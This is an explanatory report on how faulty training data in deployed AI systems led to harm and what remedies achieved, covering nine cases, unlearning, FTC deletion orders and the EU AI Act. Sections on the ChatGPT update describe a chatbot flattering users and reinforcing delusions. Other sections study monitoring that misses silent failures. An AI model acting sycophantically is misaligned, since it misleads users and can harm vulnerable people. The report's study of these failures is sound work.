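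These lawsuits are weak evidence about the April update. ChatGPT had offered GPT-4o since May 2024, and the claim of a hasty release is about the whole model. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, argues that ChatGPT already reinforced delusions before the update, which made the problem much worse. Other suits concern events long after the rollback. In one, described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medication.

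To connect an injury to the update, a plaintiff would have to show that the conversations took place during the few days when it was in use, which saved chats could establish. The plaintiff would also need other evidence that the earlier version would probably have answered differently and that the difference affected what happened.

### Changes to the release tests

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. OpenAI said it was revising how it uses feedback in training to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It is unclear whether a sycophancy test has since stopped a release.

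The rollback returned ChatGPT to an earlier version of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying subscribers within days after many of them protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Software developers had access for longer, and Ibrahim and colleagues used a version from November 2024 for experiments that ran until April 2026.

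Ordinary chatbots still flatter their users. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found that the average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

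## How the failures were found and how far harm can be traced to data

Users noticed the fault in the ChatGPT update within days, but it took nearly five years for the public to learn how bad Idaho's records were. The table compares the nine cases and gives the time until each fault became public, which was sometimes long after people inside the organisation knew of it.

| Case | Kind of fault | Who found it | Access they needed | From deployment to public knowledge | Best measure of harm |
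|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health-care score | Proxy label | Outside researchers | Scores, inputs, label and health records | At least four years | Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients at the cut-off |
| Idaho budgets | Wrong and missing records | Plaintiffs' lawyers and their expert | The formula and sworn testimony | Nearly five years | Over $16 million in restored assistance, by the lawyers' estimate |
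| Rotterdam and Amsterdam | Selective labels | Rotterdam: audit office, then journalists. Amsterdam: the city | Rotterdam: an auditor's access, later the model file and code. Amsterdam: pilot results by group | Rotterdam: about four years. Amsterdam: months | Rotterdam: thousands investigated, with no count of the innocent. Amsterdam: no count |
| UK police face search | Photographs kept too long; training data suspected | A government laboratory; an arrested man | The software, volunteers and custody photographs; a complaint to police | At least three years | Two mistaken arrests; false positives in 5.5% of test searches for Black people and 0.04% for White people |
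| Watson for Oncology | Invented cases, labelled by one or two doctors | IBM staff, then journalists | Internal presentations | At least a year | No known injury; a blinded panel rejected 24% of Watson's options and 15% of doctors' |
| Stroke and diabetes models | Unknown provenance | A doctoral student and colleagues | Public datasets and papers | Unknown | None |
| Lee Luda | Messages used without valid consent | Users, then the regulator | Chats, then company records | Under three weeks | Awards of 100,000–400,000 won per affected user, under appeal |
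| LAION-5B | Abuse images; pictures used without consent | A Stanford researcher | The public list and lists of known abuse images | More than a year | 1,008 confirmed abuse images |
| ChatGPT update | Approval used as a proxy label | Users | Ordinary chats | Days | None for the update itself |

Both chatbot faults were found quickly because users could recognise them in a single reply. A patient or welfare claimant usually sees only the decision in their own case, but finding a disparity requires comparing many cases.

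Secrecy caused part of the delay. The Home Office had the laboratory's first findings about 20 months before it published them, and an IBM executive criticised Watson's training cases internally about a year before the press reported it. Idaho's own staff had discarded the bad records.

How well researchers could measure the harm depended more on their access to records than on how severe the harm was. The health-care researchers have precise figures because they could compare scores with patients' health. Nobody has equivalent records for the stroke and diabetes models, so the lack of a figure doesn't mean they were safe.

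### Why ordinary monitoring misses data faults

Operators commonly monitor error messages, response times and availability. These measures can all look normal when a system is built on faulty data, because it still responds promptly and in the right format. Testing its accuracy helps little if the test uses the same kind of label as the training data.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses its title phrase to describe a system that is failing while every measurement in use stays within its normal range. Sometimes a suitable test exists but nobody runs it. For example, hospitals could have compared Optum's scores with patients' chronic conditions, and OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. In other cases no available measurement can reveal the failure. No test of the stroke file can show whether its patients exist, because the file does not contain that information.

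Bajaj examined 36 real incidents from sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and press reports, and classified 19 of them (53%) as silent. In a silent failure, no alert goes off, and someone discovers the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, but 8 of the 13 safety and compliance failures were. The median time to detection was two hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for failures of the evaluation itself.

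The 53% applies only to the incidents Bajaj used, which were serious enough to reach the public record, and not to AI failures in general. Failures that nobody noticed could not be included. The five evaluation failures counted as silent by definition, and without them the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer reviewed a sample of 20 and agreed on the type of failure in every one, but did not check which were silent. The list also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which did not use machine learning.

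Interviews with practitioners suggest why tests for data faults are often missing. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the European Union who worked on machine-learning systems or compliance. Several said that models did well on overall measures but much worse for particular groups, and that deadlines made this hard to fix. Some teams reconstructed the history of their data only after something had failed or a regulator had asked. A data scientist at a bank joked that tracing one dataset from start to finish would mean having to "chase down five different teams and seven different tools".

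Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, many in the car industry, for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*. Teams checked their own sources or models, but nobody was responsible for the whole path from the data to the system's behaviour, so a fault could pass through several stages that each looked correct. One team looked for bad labels by finding examples where its model's prediction differed strongly from the recorded label. This method finds errors that staff would never have time to find, but it misses common mistakes that the model has learned.

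Another participant studied crashes using equipment inside the vehicles, but the most violent crashes destroyed that equipment. A file of 10,000 crashes could therefore look complete while lacking "the 10% most important crashes", which the participant said included 95% of fatal accidents. Both interview studies are small and rely on people's accounts of their own work, so they help explain how faults persist but don't show how common those faults are.

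### A ladder of causal evidence

A system can have bad data and do harm without the data being the cause. The harm due to the data is a difference between two situations:

harm due to the data = harm with the faulty data − harm with sound data, everything else unchanged

Nobody can observe both situations for the same people at the same time, so investigators have to use substitutes. Roughly from weakest to strongest, these are:

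1. A fault and a harm occur in the same system.
2. A test under controlled conditions finds a disparity.
3. A change to the data or the label removes the disparity.
4. Investigators trace what happened to a particular person to a particular output.

Investigators can test whether data affected a system's outputs by changing the data, and whether an output harmed someone by tracing that person's case. Strong evidence for one of these links does not establish the other.

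The best evidence that a label caused a disparity comes from the health-care score. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and changing the label while keeping the same model design reduced that gap by 84%. But nobody has traced a patient's worse health to the score.

Amsterdam's reweighting also nearly removed a disparity, but only on old applications. Reweighting can remove a disparity whatever its cause, so even lasting success would not have proved that biased labels caused this one. The journalists' controlled test of Rotterdam's model does not show whether the city's selection of past cases caused the model to treat people differently.

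The British laboratory's results also come from a controlled test, and they do not establish what role training data played. Alvi Choudhury's arrest, however, can be traced to a particular face match and to a fault in the reference data. No other case connects a data fault to a named person so directly. If police had deleted the photograph from his earlier mistaken arrest, the search could not have returned it, although it might have returned another innocent man.

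In Idaho, anyone with the formula and a completed form could work out a person's budget to the dollar. But nobody refitted the formula to sound records, so the size of a cut has not been linked to the bad data. The evidence about the records themselves remains at the weakest level.

The evidence about the data behind Watson and the ChatGPT update is no stronger, because nobody appears to have published a comparison of either with a version trained on different data. The stroke and diabetes models have no documented harm to trace to data.

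Lee Luda and LAION-5B do not fit the ladder well, because much of the harm did not depend on a model's output. The evidence on whether the abuse images in LAION-5B also made image generators more dangerous reaches only the lowest rung. Lee Luda's leaks would reach the top rung if a log matched the chatbot's replies to the stored messages, but no such log is public.

### Whether harm is mainly a data problem

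In June 2020 a tool for sharpening blurred faces turned a pixelated picture of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, responded on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, objected that "you can't just reduce harms to dataset bias."

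LeCun replied that he had not called data the only cause, according to an account of the exchange in The Gradient, an online AI magazine. He also listed the features a model uses, its architecture, its training objective and how people deploy it. He still considered data the primary source of bias in modern systems, because they learn from raw inputs instead of features that people have designed.

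LeCun preferred to balance the groups during training, but another researcher pointed out that this was also a choice about the algorithm. Amsterdam's weights are also hard to classify as a change to the data or to the algorithm, since they changed how much each record counted without changing any record. Optum's use of cost as the label can be described as either a fault in the data or a bad choice of what to predict, and the 84% reduction is consistent with both.

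In *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical analysis of the dispute, Stinson (2025) separates where a bias arises from who is responsible for it. One of Stinson's examples is a harm that correcting the data could not have prevented. Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes alphabetically in 2020 and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons, although every name was correct.

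Biased decisions can produce a model with the opposite bias. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) describes conditions under which selective labels cause this reversal. Suppose police search 100 people in each of two groups on strong suspicion and find contraband on 40 in each. They also search 200 more people in the second group on weak suspicion and find it on 20. The records show contraband on 40% of the people searched in the first group and 20% (60 of 300) in the second. A model without data on the strength of suspicion will rate the second group as less likely to carry contraband, although police treated that group worse.

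Selective labels may also explain a reversal in Amsterdam, where caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, but the first model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Sara Hooker (2021) argued in *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* that model design can also create or worsen bias. Her examples are the length of training and differential privacy, a technique that usually adds noise so that a model reveals little about any individual. The noise can hide more of the pattern in a group with few examples, so the model may lose more accuracy for that group than for others.

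Hooker also doubted that developers could solve the problem through data alone. As *Bias in the Machine?* explains, they would need to know in advance which sensitive traits matter and have complete, reliable records of them. Amsterdam's case supports this doubt. The city adjusted for nationality, but a gap it had not tested for, between parents and other applicants, grew. None of the nine cases tests her points about training length or privacy.

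Other critics put more weight on how institutions use outputs. Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is (… and what it is not)* (2021) cites judges in Kentucky who more often overrode recommendations to grant bail when defendants were Black than when they were White. Even an unbiased recommendation would lead to unequal treatment if judges used it this way.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, offer broader evidence from 1,331 published incidents involving children. They attributed 779 (59%) mainly to failures of deployment, organisation or governance, and 196 (15%) mainly to model or technical failures, which include poor data. They describe these links as associations rather than causes, and as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately. Their method also favours causes that occur late in the chain of events, because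 they coded each incident only for the failure closest to the harm, and training data are usually much further back.

The institutional view fits Idaho and the British arrests well. A hearing officer with the power to raise a budget, or a detective who checked an alibi, could have stopped a wrong output from hurting someone. The view explains much less about Lee Luda or LAION-5B, where collecting the data was itself a large part of the harm.

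Some harms may have no main cause. Deleting Choudhury's photograph, a lower match score or an early check of his alibi could each have prevented the arrest, so dividing the blame into percentages would be arbitrary.

### What incident databases can count

Incident databases cover far more than nine cases. They can count published events, sort them by type, company or year, and set a minimum for the harm that has occurred. They cannot show how often a kind of system causes harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three quantities, which one can write as:

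recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

If use doubles, harm per use halves and the share of harm reported triples, the reported count triples even though total harm has not changed.

Entries also differ greatly in how many instances they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but estimated that the 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because some described many users at once. The database records the disparity in British police searches as a single entry, *Incident 1305*. The entry is dated 5 December 2025, the day after the Home Office published the test results and years after police began using the software.

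By September 2026, the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed incidents numbered up to 1697. Recent entries included a medical transcription tool that invented a patient's drug use and a police officer who used licence-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing. A count of these incidents is a poor measure of data failures because it includes cases like the officer's misuse, which did not depend on any error in the system.

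Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of use. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) could calculate one for self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report collisions and has records of the miles the cars drive. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most other systems, figures on use do not exist or are not public. The EU's AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents but does not require authorities to combine or publish them.

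Databases reveal even less about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they mostly hold general information from public reports, and cites a chatbot whose offensive remarks about minorities were labelled "distributional bias". Such a label can name a fault in the data without anyone examining the data. Coverage is also uneven. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that relying on the media over-represents large, English-speaking companies and organisations. In *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, one research site supplied the most records.

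### The effect of choosing well-known cases

A comparison of nine well-known cases has these weaknesses to a greater degree. Faults that developers find and fix before launch rarely make the news, so famous cases probably make outsiders' role in finding faults look larger than it is. Famous cases are also more likely to involve faults that are easy to explain, such as a wrong label or an abusive picture, than small errors spread across thousands of decisions.

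The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical. Suppose half of all faults are found after three years and the other half after 20. Someone who lists the known faults ten years after deployment will see only the first half, and may conclude that three years is normal.

The nine failures also cannot show how much faulty data raise the risk of harm, because all nine systems were chosen for having a suspected or proven data fault. To measure that, a researcher would need to examine a random sample of deployed systems in the same way, including ones with sound data and ones that harmed nobody. The planned audit of 100 Kaggle datasets could at least show how common missing provenance is on that site, if the team chooses the datasets at random.

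## What repair, withdrawal and compensation achieved

Most of the remedies in the nine cases changed what a system would do next and left earlier harm as it was.

| Remedy | Case | What it achieved | What it left unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the label | US health-care score | Cut Black patients' excess illness at equal scores by 84% in a test | Patients already passed over; possibly the product on sale |
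| Reweighting data | Amsterdam | Nearly equal shares of wrong flags by nationality on old applications | The doubtful labels; bias on new applications |
| Raising a threshold | UK police | Much less bias, for about a month | The software, and the forces' loss of leads |
| Replacing a model | ChatGPT, Idaho | ChatGPT: an end to the update within days. Idaho: no replacement yet | ChatGPT: milder flattery. Idaho: the old formula for newcomers |
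| Withdrawing a system | Rotterdam, Amsterdam | No new scores | Needless investigations; caseworkers' own bias |
| Removing a dataset | LAION-5B | No new downloads from LAION | Existing copies and trained models |
| Retracting papers | Stroke and diabetes models | A warning on seven of 125 papers | Online calculators, reviews and the data |
| Paying those harmed | Lee Luda | 100,000–400,000 won per affected user, under appeal | The loss of privacy; people who did not sue |

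Changing the label addressed the fault most directly, because the new model was trained to predict something closer to what hospitals wanted to know. A higher threshold is the easiest remedy to undo. Police chiefs restored the old threshold as soon as forces complained, whereas a company that has changed its label has to train and release another model to reverse the change.

The value of withdrawal depends on what takes the system's place:

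benefit of withdrawal = harm with the system − harm with its replacement

Amsterdam is the only case in which anyone tested both the model and the caseworkers for bias. The caseworkers were also biased, though less than the first model. Rotterdam stopped using its model without publishing a similar comparison, so it is unknown how much its residents gained.

In Idaho, the court did not know what budget a sound formula would have given each person, so it restored the budgets people had before the cuts. This remedy was rough, but it returned money to people while the experts were still arguing about the formula.

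### Why deleting data leaves a trained model unchanged

Training turns examples into numbers, called weights, and the model then works without the examples. In the earlier illustration, the recorded costs of ten Idaho participants averaged $42,500 because three of the records lacked half of the payments. If the department had shredded all ten records after fitting its formula, the formula would still have set budgets at $42,500.

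The influence of the three bad records can be removed from an average by subtraction:

(10 × $42,500 − 3 × $25,000) / 7 = $50,000

This needs the bad records themselves, so a department that destroyed them first could no longer make the correction.

A neural network offers no such shortcut, because its training consists of many small steps:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient shows how the error on the current examples would change if each weight changed slightly. It depends on the old weights, which depend on every example the software has already used. A photograph that altered the weights at step 10 therefore also affected every later step, so subtracting a fixed amount would not remove its effect.

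### Retraining and machine unlearning

The surest repair is to train a new model without the unwanted data. The developer must know which records to leave out, still have the rest, and pay for the training again. An engineer interviewed by Wang and Groth doubted that this was practical each time a customer asked for deletion, saying that "retraining becomes expensive or infeasible."

Machine unlearning methods aim to get close to the retrained model with less computation. In one method, which must be set up before training, the developer divides the training data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. To remove one person's record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which takes about 5% of the computation needed to retrain all 20.

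Splitting the training data among separate models no longer reduces retraining when the unwanted records are scattered. If 100 of them are spread at random across 20 parts, the chance that any given part contains none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the developer would probably have to retrain all 20 models.

Other methods train a finished model further so that it does badly on the unwanted material but keeps its other abilities. These methods need less computation, but it is hard to tell whether the material is gone or just harder to extract. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models treated this way in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. With methods designed to preserve other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after the researchers compressed them.

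Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that the model can run on a smaller computer. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.437 to 0.441. If the software then rounds weights to one decimal place, both values become 0.4 and the change is lost. Unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities tend to move the weights only slightly, which makes their changes vulnerable to rounding. A regulator could test the full model, find nothing wrong, and not know that an ordinary compression tool would bring back the material that unlearning was meant to remove.

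Unlearning suits data a company should not have taken. It helps much less with bad labels, because removing the influence of a wrong label does not supply the right one. Optum's model learned only from costs, so unlearning them all would have left it with no basis for its predictions.

### Orders to destroy models

Regulators can avoid these technical doubts by ordering a company to destroy the model. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, first did so in 2019. The agency ordered the deletion of algorithms derived from data that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had illegally collected from Facebook users, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

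In January 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and had kept pictures from people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm developed even partly with the unlawfully collected data. According to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*, the reasoning is that algorithms are a product of the data they learn from, so deleting only the data would let the company keep the benefit.

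The next year, the FTC applied the same remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app had collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and agreed to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In neither case did the FTC have to show that a model had made a mistake, because the violation was in how the companies had obtained or kept the data.

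The FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid was about mistakes in the pharmacy chain's use of face recognition to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. According to the FTC, the company had collected tens of thousands of images of these people, many of poor quality. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya noted that some came from security cameras and media reports, and that the company trained staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

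A supplier had warned Rite Aid that "without good quality photos, an enrollment is not useful". The FTC alleged that the company regularly broke its own standards for picture quality by using blurred images taken in poor light. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not asked one supplier for accuracy results, although the company already knew about false matches.

Rite Aid's facial recognition software produced thousands of false matches. These were more likely in stores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where White people were, according to the law firm Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*. Most enrolments came with an instruction for staff to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. In one case, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

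Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for five years, to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies holding the material to delete it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*, the company said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, and that they concerned a pilot in a limited number of stores that had ended more than three years earlier. Because the case settled, no court decided which account was right.

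The ban probably mattered more than destroying the algorithms, since without it Rite Aid could have bought another system and filled it with the same kind of pictures. Neither measure compensated the shoppers whom staff had confronted. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, years before the ban was due to end.

Legal scholars have criticised the use of model deletion as a single remedy for such different problems. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee distinguishes harm done in creating a model from harm done in using it, and argues that deletion is often inappropriate. According to a review on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell, Daniel Wilf-Townsend sees benefits in deletion but worries that it can be disproportionate. If a company took 1,000 of its million training examples unlawfully, deleting the model would also cost it the value of the other 999,000. The threat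 of deletion may still deter companies better than a small fine, particularly if the penalty grows with the value of the model.

### The FTC's retreat from deletion

The FTC does not appear to have announced a new order to destroy a trained model in 2025 or 2026 under the current administration. Commissioner Mark Meador said that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). A $10 million settlement over children's privacy did not require Disney to delete data.

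The FTC has continued to order the deletion of data. In 2025 the toy maker Apitor had to delete information it had collected from children without their parents' consent, according to the US Department of Justice. In June 2026 the FTC ordered an education company to delete unnecessary data after a breach affecting more than 10.1 million students, as Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) reports. Neither case seems to have involved a model.

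On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had broken its privacy promises by giving personal data to an outside company. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* identifies the company as Clarifai, a face-recognition business in which OkCupid's founders had invested. In 2014 OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million photographs, with location and demographic data, and placed no restrictions on their use.

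The facts resembled those in the Everalbum case, but this settlement required neither payment nor deletion. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs. It later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The deletion came some 12 years after the transfer, and Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models. No outside inspection appears to have confirmed the deletion, and it is unknown whether models derived from the photographs survive elsewhere.

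### Bartz v. Anthropic

Everalbum had to destroy its models but paid no fine. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion and kept its models. The authors had sued it for downloading millions of pirated books from the online collections LibGen and PiLiMi. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally but not on illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). The parties settled that August, before a trial over the pirated copies.

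The US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) on 20 July. The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. By mid-April, rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works. The lawyers requested $187.5 million in fees, and the judge awarded about $101.6 million. After all deductions, about $3,127 remains for each claimed work, according to a calculation quoted in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Authors whose publishing contracts are still in force usually split this equally with their publishers.

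Writer Beware cites estimates that fewer than 10% of eligible people take part in a typical class action. In this case, the administrator could find most eligible people because each listed book had a commercial identifier and a copyright registration. It sent notices to nearly 595,000 potential claimants. Nobody has comparable records for the people pictured in LAION-5B, or for those whose partners gave their messages to Scatter Lab.

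The same requirement excluded authors whose books Anthropic had also downloaded but whose publishers had not registered the copyright in time, so the payment reflects legal entitlement more than loss. US copyright law sets damages per work and does not require an author to prove lost sales. This helps explain why the owners of one book received at least ten times as much as a Lee Luda user received for intimate messages.

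Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies except scanned ones, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*. One objector also wanted AI models deleted, but the court held that this went beyond the scope of the settlement. The court also noted Anthropic's statement that it had not trained any of its commercially released language models on any part of either collection.

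If that statement is correct, the released models contain nothing from these files to remove. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic never released, and the settlement does not describe any outside check of the training data. Rights holders gave up claims over past copying and training, but they can still sue over the models' outputs and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025.

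Several appeals followed the approval. Two law firms challenged their exclusion from the fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*, and one rights holder objected to the terms. The status of these appeals is unclear. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the administrator expected to send the first payments, about 70% of each award, in the week of 23 November 2026. The rest will follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund, which is due in 2027.

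### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Fines and settlements come after a company has used the data. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets conditions that a provider must meet before putting a high-risk system on the market. Many uses in welfare, recruitment, credit and policing count as high-risk.

Article 10 of the Act covers training, validation and testing data. Providers must record where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must examine the labelling and cleaning, state what the data are supposed to measure, look for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, and identify gaps. The data must also suit the place and setting where customers will use the system.

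These duties correspond closely to several of the nine faults. A provider that had to state what its data measured would have had to record that it used cost as a measure of illness. If it also had to record where its data came from, "confidential source" would not have been enough to allow use of the stroke file. But Article 10 does not cover reference data, such as the custody photograph that led police to Alvi Choudhury, and flattering users does not by itself make a chatbot like ChatGPT high-risk.

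The European Commission's 2021 draft required data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Critics objected that no large dataset could satisfy this. If people label a million records and get 99.9% of them right, a thousand errors remain, and a second round of checking will introduce new ones. A provider that checks 300 random records and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the records are wrong, but it cannot claim that none are.

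The term "representative" raises a similar problem, because data can be representative only of a particular population. Rotterdam's data might have represented the people the city had investigated, but the city used the model to score everyone on benefits.

The final text answers these objections with qualifications. Data must be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose. They must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. These terms make the duty possible to meet and identify the relevant population, but the provider still decides, at least at first, how much is sufficient. The Act sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of records for each group, so a regulator that disagreed would have to argue about the particular system.

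These requirements were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them, partly because the technical standards meant to explain them were late. Under the 2026 amendments, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of products already subject to EU safety law.

### What practitioners say about complying

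Wang and Groth interviewed practitioners between April and December 2025, so their findings cover preparation for the AI Act, not experience of its enforcement. The practitioners treated the General Data Protection Regulation as a routine part of their work but knew much less about the AI Act. None of their organisations had a unified set of bias-testing tools that would satisfy Article 10 of the Act, and most relied on one-off scripts.

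The researchers asked what people would do with a promising dataset of unclear origin. Several would refuse to use it until someone had established how it was collected and on what legal basis. One called such a dataset "a time bomb". Another admitted they might try it "just to see if it helps", knowing that this would break the rules.

Responsibility was also uncertain. A data analyst recalled that the technical team had expected the lawyers to review its procedures, while the lawyers thought the technical team was in control of them. Some teams treated legal approval as a one-time hurdle and then felt free to change the system until the next major review. They could add a data source that changed the model's behaviour and legal position, and their software would record only a new version number.

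Participants asked for templates, checklists and plain explanations of what regulators expected. These would help teams interpret the Act's general wording. But a checklist can encourage a team to fill in the boxes and leave somebody else to answer difficult questions, such as whether a label measures the right thing.

### Dataset documentation

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset should come with a datasheet, a document that answers standard questions such as who made the dataset and why, whom it covers, how its makers collected and labelled the records, whether the people in it consented, and which uses would be unsuitable. Article 10 of the EU AI Act now requires much of this information for high-risk systems.

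There is some evidence that datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems in data. *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (Boyd, 2021) reports a small experiment in which engineers were given a task that used a problematic dataset, and only some of them received a datasheet. Those who had one tended to raise ethical concerns earlier and more often. The task was artificial, so the experiment does not show whether they would have refused to use the data under a real deadline.

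Dataset documentation is also uneven. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) covers 7,433 dataset descriptions on the hosting site Hugging Face. Makers had filled in every section the site suggests for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or the makers of popular datasets may take more care over it.

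In the companies that Wang and Groth studied, staff usually wrote such documents after finishing the work, and the documents soon went out of date. One person in finance spent weeks each year on a 200-page report that explained the team's technical process in plain language. Chatbots could summarise the code but could not keep the report consistent with it.

Even an accurate warning may have little effect if nobody has to act on it. Companies and researchers ignored the limits on use that came with LAION-5B and the stroke file.
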